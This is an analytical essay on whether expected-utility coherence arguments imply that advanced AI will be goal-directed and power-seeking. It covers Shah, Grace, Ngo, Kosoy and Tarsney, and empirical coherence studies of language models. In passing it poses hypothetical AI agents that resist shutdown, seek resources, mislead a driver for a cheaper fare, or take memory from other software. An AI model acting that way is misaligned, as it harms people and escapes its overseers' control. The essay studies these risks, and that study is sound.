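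Expected-utility theory requires coherent preferences over gambles as well as transitive preferences over outcomes. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues found that large models' preferences over gambles broadly fit the theory. He also describes later stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) that found substantial remaining incoherence, and he considers the strength of the original finding contested. He also cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, but fewer when models did more reasoning.

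These results concern what models say they prefer. A model that ranks two outcomes consistently in a questionnaire might still act inconsistently when it has a budget to spend. The trend with size also doesn't show that losses made the models coherent, because the models lost nothing by giving circular preferences. Large models may have learned an orderly ranking from text by people whose own preferences are mostly orderly. That would be an effect of training, but not the pressure against waste that the selection argument describes.

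A joint rise in ability and coherence is a warning sign by Sohl-Dickstein's standard. *Utility Engineering* found such a rise, while his survey found that coherence fell as ability rose. The two findings are compatible because a model can consistently rank unrelated things, such as parrots and property rights, and still seem to people to have no steady purpose.

### Coherence as a training target

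Developers could also train for coherence directly. Andrews proposes three ways to measure it from a model's answers without labeling the right ones. Each gives a penalty that is zero when some set of beliefs or preferences could explain all the answers. Developers could report the penalty as a test result or subtract it from a model's score in training.

For beliefs, the penalty is the largest sure profit a bookmaker could make per unit staked. The earlier agent with a credence of 0.6 in each of heads and tails gave its bookmaker a sure profit of £2 on £20 of tickets, so its penalty is 0.1. Training could reduce the penalty to zero by moving both credences to 0.5, or by moving them to 0.9 and 0.1, which are coherent but badly wrong about a fair coin.

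For preferences, Andrews suggests giving a model a budget and varying the prices. Suppose it has £10 to spend on fruit:

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | What the model buys | Cost of buying the other week's fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | £8 |
| Week 2 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | £8 |

Each week, the model could have bought the other week's fruit and kept £2, so no fixed ranking that places more fruit above less can explain both purchases. One standard index measures how far the budgets in these comparisons must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Here they must shrink from £10 to £8, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is the remaining 0.2.

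Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on this index in four kinds of decision, higher than people in comparable experiments. The choices involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, so there were few chances for them to contradict each other. In other work he cites, giving models a role such as "economist" made their choices noticeably less consistent.

Andrews's third measurement tests beliefs and preferences together. A model divides money between assets that pay out in different circumstances, and the test checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain all its purchases. This is the closest of the three to expected-utility theory as writers on AI risk use it. He says nobody seems to have run such a test on language models.

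Penalties like these would change the balance that Bales describes. Developers would no longer have to wait for an inconsistency to cost money, because they could use a computer to generate thousands of artificial choices and penalize inconsistencies that no real trader would ever find. Andrews suggests using a second model to look for the choices most likely to expose a contradiction, and rewording a choice to see whether the answer changes.

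But developers would have to want this, and some may prefer a model that treats unknown odds more cautiously than known ones, which the full theory rules out. A penalty of zero would show only that the model is coherent across the choices it has faced. Andrews hasn't trained a model this way, and he stresses that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals.

Training can sometimes improve coherence without aiming at it. Andrews describes an experiment by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to make a language model better at forecasting. Its forecasts of logically related events also became harder to exploit, although the training did not reward consistency. This fits the selection route well, but it concerns beliefs rather than preferences. Beliefs have an advantage because every accurate forecaster has to approach the same probabilities, whereas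 two agents can be equally good at getting what they want while wanting different things.

### Predictions that a model expects to change

A model can also be accurate without being coherent. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.75, but expects that after the next weather reading it will be equally likely to say 0.7 or 0.3. Its expected later prediction is 0.5, which differs from its current 0.75, so the model is incoherent.

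They prove how much this can cost. Let *D* be the total variation distance between the current prediction and the expected later one, which for a yes-or-no question is simply the difference between the two probabilities. If the model trades at prices it considers fair and must always be able to pay what it might owe, the largest share of its wealth that a bookmaker can be sure of taking is

*D* / (1 + *D*)

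In the rain example, *D* is 0.25 and the share is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. If the model starts with £100, the bookmaker can take £20 as follows:

1. The model pays £60 for a ticket worth £80 if it rains, which is 0.75 × £80.
2. It also receives £40 for promising to pay, after the reading, whatever it then thinks such a ticket is worth. It expects that to be 0.5 × £80. It now has £80.
3. If the reading leads the model to say 0.7, it owes £56 on that promise, and it sells the bookmaker a ticket like the one it holds for £56. If the prediction is 0.3, both sums are £24.
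4. If it rains, it collects £80 on its first ticket and pays £80 on the one it sold. If it stays dry, it collects and pays nothing. It has £80 either way.

A smaller inconsistency costs less. If *D* is 0.01, a bookmaker can be sure of taking at most about 1%. Like other money pumps, this one works only if the bookmaker knows how the model will update and the model accepts every bet.

Reason and colleagues then measured the incoherence of several kinds of statistical model. Their incoherence ratio compares the part of an update that the model could have foreseen with the part that depends on the new data. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network trained to make predictions from tables, was the most accurate method on seven of eight datasets. On all five datasets that involved sorting cases into categories, TabPFN was at least ten times as incoherent as a nearly coherent method that was usually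 less accurate. Developers who selected models only for accuracy would generally have kept TabPFN and its incoherence.

Incoherence did affect decisions in their experiments. The researchers used models to choose which data to collect next, with two formulas that always agree for a coherent model. For eight approximate models, the formulas disagreed in 26% to 80% of decisions. How much a disagreement hurt the results depended on the model's accuracy and was unrelated to how incoherent the model was.

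In a simpler experiment, one approximate model collected worse data than random choice when it used one formula, but nearly matched an exactly coherent model when it used the other. A developer who noticed the poor results could therefore change the formula and leave the model as incoherent as before. The taxi agent could similarly stop its losses by adopting a rule about which trades to refuse, while keeping its circular preferences.

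This evidence concerns beliefs and how they change, which is one part of expected-utility coherence. It doesn't cover preferences, and most of the models were small statistical models rather than agents with goals. It still counts against assuming that whatever makes a system perform well also makes it coherent.

### Separating training from self-repair

The four studies that measured coherence directly differ both in what they count as coherence and in what they compared:

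| Study | What counts as coherence | What differed between the cases compared |
|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein | People's impression that an entity has consistent goals | The entity and its judged intelligence |
| Hägele and colleagues | A small random share of total error | Task, length of reasoning and model size |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Stated preferences that fit one ranking | Model size and ability |
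| Reason and colleagues | Predictions that match the average of expected later ones | Type of model and method of updating |

None of these studies varied whether training penalized sure losses, or whether a system could change its own preferences. The models in the last three studies had no opportunity to rewrite themselves, so any coherence they had came from how people built and trained them. The results are therefore more relevant to selection than to reflection, but they don't show which part of the training was responsible.

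The forecasting experiment by Chandak and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of training, because the researchers changed the training and the consistency of the forecasts changed with it. Tak and colleagues' finding that more reasoning reduces violations looks a little like self-repair, since longer reasoning may expose a contradiction between two answers. But the model corrects only the answer it is giving, and may be just as inconsistent the next time someone asks. Its habit of checking also comes from training, so even this result doesn't cleanly separate self-repair from training.

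An experiment could separate the effects of selection and reflection by starting with many copies of one model that all have the same circular preferences. Researchers would train one group of copies on tasks where going in circles lowers the score. A second group would get no such tasks but could propose changes to its own training data. A third group would get neither the tasks nor the chance to propose changes. The researchers would then offer every copy a new set of circular trades. If only the first group refused them, that would favor selection and show that its effects carry over to new cases. If the second group refused them too, that would be some direct evidence for reflection.

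## Whether a coherent agent must have dangerous goals

Even if training or self-repair makes an AI coherent, the argument for risk still needs a last step showing that maximizing expected utility is dangerous. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it wants a particular result in the world, and a coherent agent need not want any such result.

### A utility function for any behaviour

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018), Shah showed that some utility function fits any agent at all. An agent's policy specifies the action it takes after each possible history of the world so far. For any policy, define

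U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 if it doesn't

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, the most any policy can score. The taxi agent, for example, scores 3 for riding from Berkeley to San Francisco, on to San Jose and back to Berkeley. Staying in Berkeley would score less, and the $150 it spends doesn't count against it because this utility function ignores money.

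A researcher who had earlier published a version of the construction pointed out that it needs an adjustment when an agent's own action can end its run. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch at every step, and its third twitch hits its off switch, so it scores 3. A robot that held still at the third step would lose that point but could twitch at the next 97 steps, scoring 99 out of a possible 100. To make the original policy the best one, the utility function has to give 0 for every step after the first departure from that policy, so that the robot that holds still scores only 2.

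Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. None of them is goal-directed, in the sense of tending to bring about certain outcomes across varied situations. Yet each maximizes some utility function, and a trader has no obvious way to exploit any of them. They could also be intelligent, since an agent might predict the world accurately without using its predictions to choose actions.

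Unlike a robot that tries to twitch as often as possible, the twitching robot has no reason to guard against breakdowns or stockpile spare parts. It is a random number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks, it stops twitching, and Shah's construction assigns the highest utility to a history in which it broke at that moment.

Shah later gave a more intuitive reason to doubt that the representation theorem could show that AI is dangerous. In a world without chance, where an AI can predict everything, continuity and independence would almost never apply because they are about gambles. The theorem would then imply little more than that the AI's preferences are transitive. If AI could still be dangerous in that world, the danger must come from something other than how it weighs probabilities.

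He suggested thinking of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With 500 possible outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs to choose between. If the agent's choices are transitive, a single ranking of the 500 outcomes describes them all, and if they satisfy the other axioms too, 500 numbers also describe its choices between gambles. But the theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are, and whether the agent is dangerous depends on which outcomes get the high ones.

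Shah granted that nobody would build an intelligent agent that merely twitches, but he pointed out that this is a fact about the people who build AI. He discussed separately whether they are likely to build goal-directed systems. Here he disputed only the claim that intelligence by itself implies goals. *The Basic AI Drives* doesn't establish that claim either, because Omohundro defines an AI as a system that has goals and acts to achieve them.

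### What the utility function may be about

One could respond by ruling out utility functions like Shah's. Bales accepts that a prediction needs some limit on what the utility function can be about, since "this system will maximize expected utility" is otherwise consistent with any behaviour. But it is hard to find a limit that excludes the twitching robot without also excluding sensible goals.

In 2019, Ngo examined this problem and considered limiting an agent to preferences over states, meaning snapshots of the world at one moment. The taxi agent would then be incoherent, as the argument intends, because a preference for travelling in circles would no longer be allowed. But the limit also excludes some natural goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot shows whether the writer has succeeded, since the records of earlier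 readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied by playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest.

The limit also excludes less behaviour than it seems to. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything and still be choosing a best option. An agent also never returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who gets back to Berkeley is older and remembers the journey. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later looks inconsistent, but they now remember refusing, so the second choice is between slightly different states. People ignore such differences, but no coherence theorem requires an AI to ignore them. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor tool for predicting real behaviour.

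A commenter tried to defend the argument by counting histories as the same outcome if no process shaping the AI would distinguish them. A company that trains an AI travel agent cares about cost and arrival times, not about exactly how a robot's arm twitches. If two patterns of twitching count as the same outcome, no utility function over outcomes can favour one over the other. The restriction is sensible, but an agent could still be indifferent between all the outcomes.

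Ngo replied that coherence doesn't help the argument much if it depends on facts about which goals to expect. The restriction comes from facts about companies and training, so it belongs to the selection route. Coherence arguments can still show that a system with preferences about cost and arrival times will waste little money or time, but someone first has to show that it has those preferences.

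### When it helps to call a system a maximizer

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez (2019) agrees that Shah's argument is technically sound. But instead of restricting utility functions, he suggests that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximizing a particular utility function, given particular beliefs.

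"Best" could mean quickest. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is usually quicker to ask which move would help it win. "Best" could also mean shortest. A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. A program that treats the robot as a maximizer would have to model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible twitch, and then select the actual ones. It would be far longer and no more accurate, so the robot isn't goal-directed.

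Shah objected that using this definition to argue for AI risk proves too much. Many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, best predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops want something, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. Another commenter answered that a mouse also counts as an agent by this definition but isn't dangerous, and that the danger grows with the power of the optimizer in the best model.

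The version about program length works better for laptops because it depends much less on how much the observer knows. But it is hard to apply to a system that doesn't exist yet. A commenter noted that people would have to work out how a proposed AI would behave to find out whether it would fit the model of a maximizer, and could then check directly whether it would deceive them. Fernandez expects most systems more intelligent than people to fit the model, but he doesn't argue for this in the post, and it doesn't follow from the axioms.

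### A push towards goals

Grace accepts that a coherent agent could behave in any way, but objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas a forecast needs probabilities. Coherence could make some behaviours much more likely without ruling out any others.

Her point about the two parked couples also applies to Shah's twitching robot. If the robot twitches because several of its urges interfere with one another, and it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to change, even though Shah's construction fits its behaviour perfectly.

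Grace then argues that resolving such conflicts usually makes an agent more goal-directed, because conflict wastes effort. For example, if two people take turns driving a car at 60 miles an hour, one heading north and the other south, and swap every hour, they will be back where they started after ten hours. If they agree on one direction, they will be 600 miles away. Similarly, a company with three successive chief executives who have different priorities may expand into textiles under one and cut everything outside its main business under the next.

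AI systems that have anything like preferences probably start with ordinary ones, about money, points or clicks. Grace thinks such a system is unlikely to end up wanting one exact sequence of twitches, because she expects fixing incoherent preferences to leave an agent much as it was. She offers these as plausible guesses and doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed.

In a comment on Grace's essay, Ngo objected that she hadn't explained what these inner preferences are. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die from enough damage, but that doesn't mean people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that a proof that doctors should treat the wounded as if they had health points would still be a great advance. Ngo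 agreed that the proof might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but he wouldn't want anyone to use it to design an artificial liver.

Ngo's objection weakens predictions that a system will fix its own incoherence more than it weakens predictions about the effects of training. A system can resolve a conflict between its preferences only if something inside it corresponds to those preferences, but training can penalize wasteful behavior regardless of how the system works internally.

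Shah and Grace disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. In their exchange, Grace distinguished agents that weakly have goals from agents that strongly have them, and said she thought coherence pushes agents from weak goals towards strong ones. Shah agreed, at least for agents that care about fairly simple things, but he doubted that intelligence implies having goals at all. He questioned whether GPT-3 cares about anything, and didn't find it obvious in advance that highly intelligent software would have to. Grace later wrote in a summary for AI Impacts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

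### Goals that the argument assumes

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of AI alignment, made a similar point in a review of Shah's post. She agreed that the theorem doesn't imply goals, but doubted that Yudkowsky had claimed it does. She read him as saying that expected-utility maximization is the right mathematical model for a goal-directed agent. The argument assumes that the agent has goals, and the theorem describes how such an agent should choose.

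Kosoy added that even this conclusion achieves little, because an agent that maximizes an unspecified utility function could do anything. She concluded that researchers need better starting assumptions for a theory of agents with goals. She still thought such agents were important to study, because people will probably need them to protect the world from a hostile AI. That would take sophisticated long-term plans, and she considered the ability to make such plans goal-directed almost by definition.

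Shah answered that an AI can plan without seeking resources or protecting itself, as Google Maps does when it plans routes. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works only within a map that people gave it, while a generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world and, if the model were good enough, learn from it that resources and survival are useful. This makes it likely that the system would know how power could help with a plan, but doesn't show that it would use that knowledge. For example, a route planner might work out that bribing an official would get a road reopened, but still only give directions.

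Shah has since come to think it more likely that powerful AI systems will be goal-directed, because his view of how people will build them changed. When he wrote the post, he didn't think that large-scale reinforcement learning would lead to very powerful AI, but he later gave this a better chance.

### An argument in two parts

When Yudkowsky restated the coherence argument in 2026, one reply divided it into two claims:

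1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matters to an agent, then a sufficiently competent one will seek power and resist interference.

According to this reply, Yudkowsky's earlier writing tended to assume claim 1 without defending it. Claim 2 alone doesn't show that an agent would be dangerous, because being very good at satisfying a desire is dangerous only for some desires. For example, an agent that wants to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment could satisfy that desire perfectly and never have a reason to acquire anything.

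Yudkowsky's point that reinforcement learning grades later outcomes supports claim 1. The critic accepted it as a valid argument, noting that developers already train AI on tasks with checkable results. The critic even expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes by default. But Yudkowsky's point is a premise about training, and no coherence theorem implies it. This matters because developers can change how they train AI, whereas a theorem would apply to every possible system.

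One participant in the discussion thought Shah's post was useful but its title false, because people use "coherence arguments" for a wide family of arguments, some of which do show that an agent has goals. A defender of the title answered that the usual arguments start by assuming that an agent skilfully satisfies its own preferences, whatever they are, and so can't show what those preferences are about. If coherence instead means success at bringing about future outcomes, then a coherent agent is goal-directed only by definition.

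The defender then distinguished two claims. The first is a forecast that developers will keep training AI on long tasks that reward results. The second is that agents which are good at getting results behave like expected-utility maximizers. The defender thought people had always used the term "coherence arguments" for the second. However the term is used, the forecast needs evidence about developers, which proofs about the axioms don't provide.

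The defender's example was a classroom with a pretend stock market. The students don't care how much fake money they end up with. They want prices they find funny, such as 666. Someone who wanted the money could make easy profits, but nobody takes them. An opponent replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who follow coherent procedures.

The opponent is right about a market where losses are permanent. But the bad traders drop out only because nobody replaces the money they lose, and they never come to want money. If the teacher hands out new money every lesson, the market can keep showing 666 all year. An AI's developers are in the teacher's position, because they decide whether a system that ignores profit keeps running.

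### Whether an agent with goals will seek power

Claim 2 also needs a defence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tests it with a mathematical model. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he says in a footnote that he is sceptical of the sure-loss argument for this assumption. He then asks what such an agent will probably do if nobody knows its goals.

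In the model, an agent moves through a series of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. The draw doesn't favour any outcome in advance, and it can produce any kind of utility function except one that gives every outcome the same value. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to the outcomes.

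Suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes. In a weak position, it can do nothing to change their probabilities, which are ⅓ each. In a strong position, it can raise any one of them to ½, leaving ¼ for each of the others. The agent does better in the strong position unless it values all three outcomes equally. Tarsney proves a general version of this. If one position extends the agent's options in every direction, an agent with random goals is practically certain to choose that position. If the position only adds some options and removes none, the agent is more likely than not to choose it, but not practically certain to, because the new options might not include anything the agent wants.

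The agent will also take risks to gain power. Suppose it can try to move from the weak position to the strong one, but the attempt fails with probability *p* and leaves it with an outcome it values at 0. If it values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, it will try whenever (1 − *p*) × ½ is more than ⅓, or *p* is less than ⅓. If it values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0, it will try only when *p* is less than 1/9, because the weak position already gives it a ⅔ chance of an outcome it values at 1.

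Tarsney shows that survival, information and general-purpose resources such as money fit this account, at least roughly, since each tends to widen an agent's options. This supports Omohundro's list of drives. But real choices usually close off some options while opening others, and then the model often can't say which position is more powerful. Tarsney's example, with ten outcomes, works as follows. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome and face equal chances of the other nine. In the other, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 25%, and each of the others has a probability of about 8%. Its expected utility depends on how easily it is pleased:

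| What the agent wants | If it can rule out one outcome | If it can raise one outcome to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one | 1 | 0.92 |
| Only one of the ten outcomes | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer, so a forecaster has to know something about where the agent's goals come from.

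This matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximizer would find such power attractive, unless it can already expect something very good or would have to give up too much in the attempt. In a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power rules out a quiet life, Tarsney thinks the tendency may predict little.

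Power in his sense also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. A powerful AI becomes a threat to people when it wants something different from what they want and won't defer to them.

Tarsney's model doesn't require preferences about how the world ends up, because its outcomes could be whole histories. Suppose a robot presses one of two buttons on each of three days and assigns a random value to each complete sequence of presses. Four of the eight sequences begin with each button, so the robot is equally likely to start with either. But if pressing the right-hand button on the first day switches the robot off for good, only one history begins with that button, while four begin with the left-hand one. The robot's favourite history then begins with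 the left-hand button four times out of five. Shah's twitching robot shows that a coherent agent can ignore its own survival, but that may be unusual among agents with random preferences.

Real AI systems don't get their goals by random draw, however, and Tarsney doesn't claim they do. He also notes that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself. If nobody knew anything about the agent, a dislike of power would be no more likely than a taste for it, so the agent might still favour power on balance. But developers who had trained an AI to dislike power would have reason to think a dislike more likely.

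### What each route leaves an agent wanting

Training that rewards results gives some reason to expect a system to care about outcomes, but perhaps only a narrow range of them. The travel agent trained on three-day trips may come to care how much money it has on the third evening, which gives it no reason to stop anyone from switching it off on the fourth day. It might still do harm during the trip, for example by misleading a driver on the second day to get a cheaper fare.

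Chess programs are the usual example of narrow goals. They play far better than any person and find plans that people miss, but one of Shah's commenters observed that nobody has seen one shut down other software on the same computer to get more processing power. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on the board, while the chess robot in Omohundro's talk also took into account the world outside the game.

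Another commenter described how a chess program might take over a computer's memory anyway. Suppose it learns by playing many games, and nobody has properly limited how much memory its search can use. A very wide search early in the game fills the memory, and the operating system closes other programs. The chess program can then search more positions and wins more often, so training reinforces wide early searches. The program would have learned to take resources from other software without knowing that other software exists. The case is hypothetical, and a memory limit would prevent it, but it shows that a system can affect things it doesn't know about.

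Competition could also favour agents with broader goals. One commenter imagined a bargain between an agent that cares mainly about the near future and another that cares about the distant future. The patient agent offers the impatient one whatever it wants until the year 2200, in return for everything afterwards. Both gain by their own standards, and neither is incoherent, but after 2200 the patient agent controls everything. This pressure requires a market in which agents can make and keep such bargains, which training a single system on three-day trips doesn't provide.

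Self-repair starts from what the agent already wants, so an agent with no preferences has nothing to repair. But if an agent has both goals and mere habits, repair may favour the goals. One commenter suggested to Shah that the goal-directed part of an AI would tend to remove the rest. Suppose a travel agent wants its customers to arrive on time but habitually greets every driver at length. The greetings cause delays, so the agent has a reason to drop them, and the habit gives it no reason to drop the goal. Shah found the suggestion plausible, but said a proof would need some assumption about the rest of the AI.

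The hospital AI that wants doctors to remain in charge at every moment is a harder case for the purge. Its preference is about a history rather than a final outcome, but unlike a mere habit, it gives the AI reasons of its own. If the AI also wants patients to survive, it can make the two preferences coherent by deciding how much risk to patients it would accept to keep the doctors in charge. It might decide that no gain in survival would justify overriding the doctors. Making its preferences coherent would then make the AI more reliable at leaving the doctors in charge.
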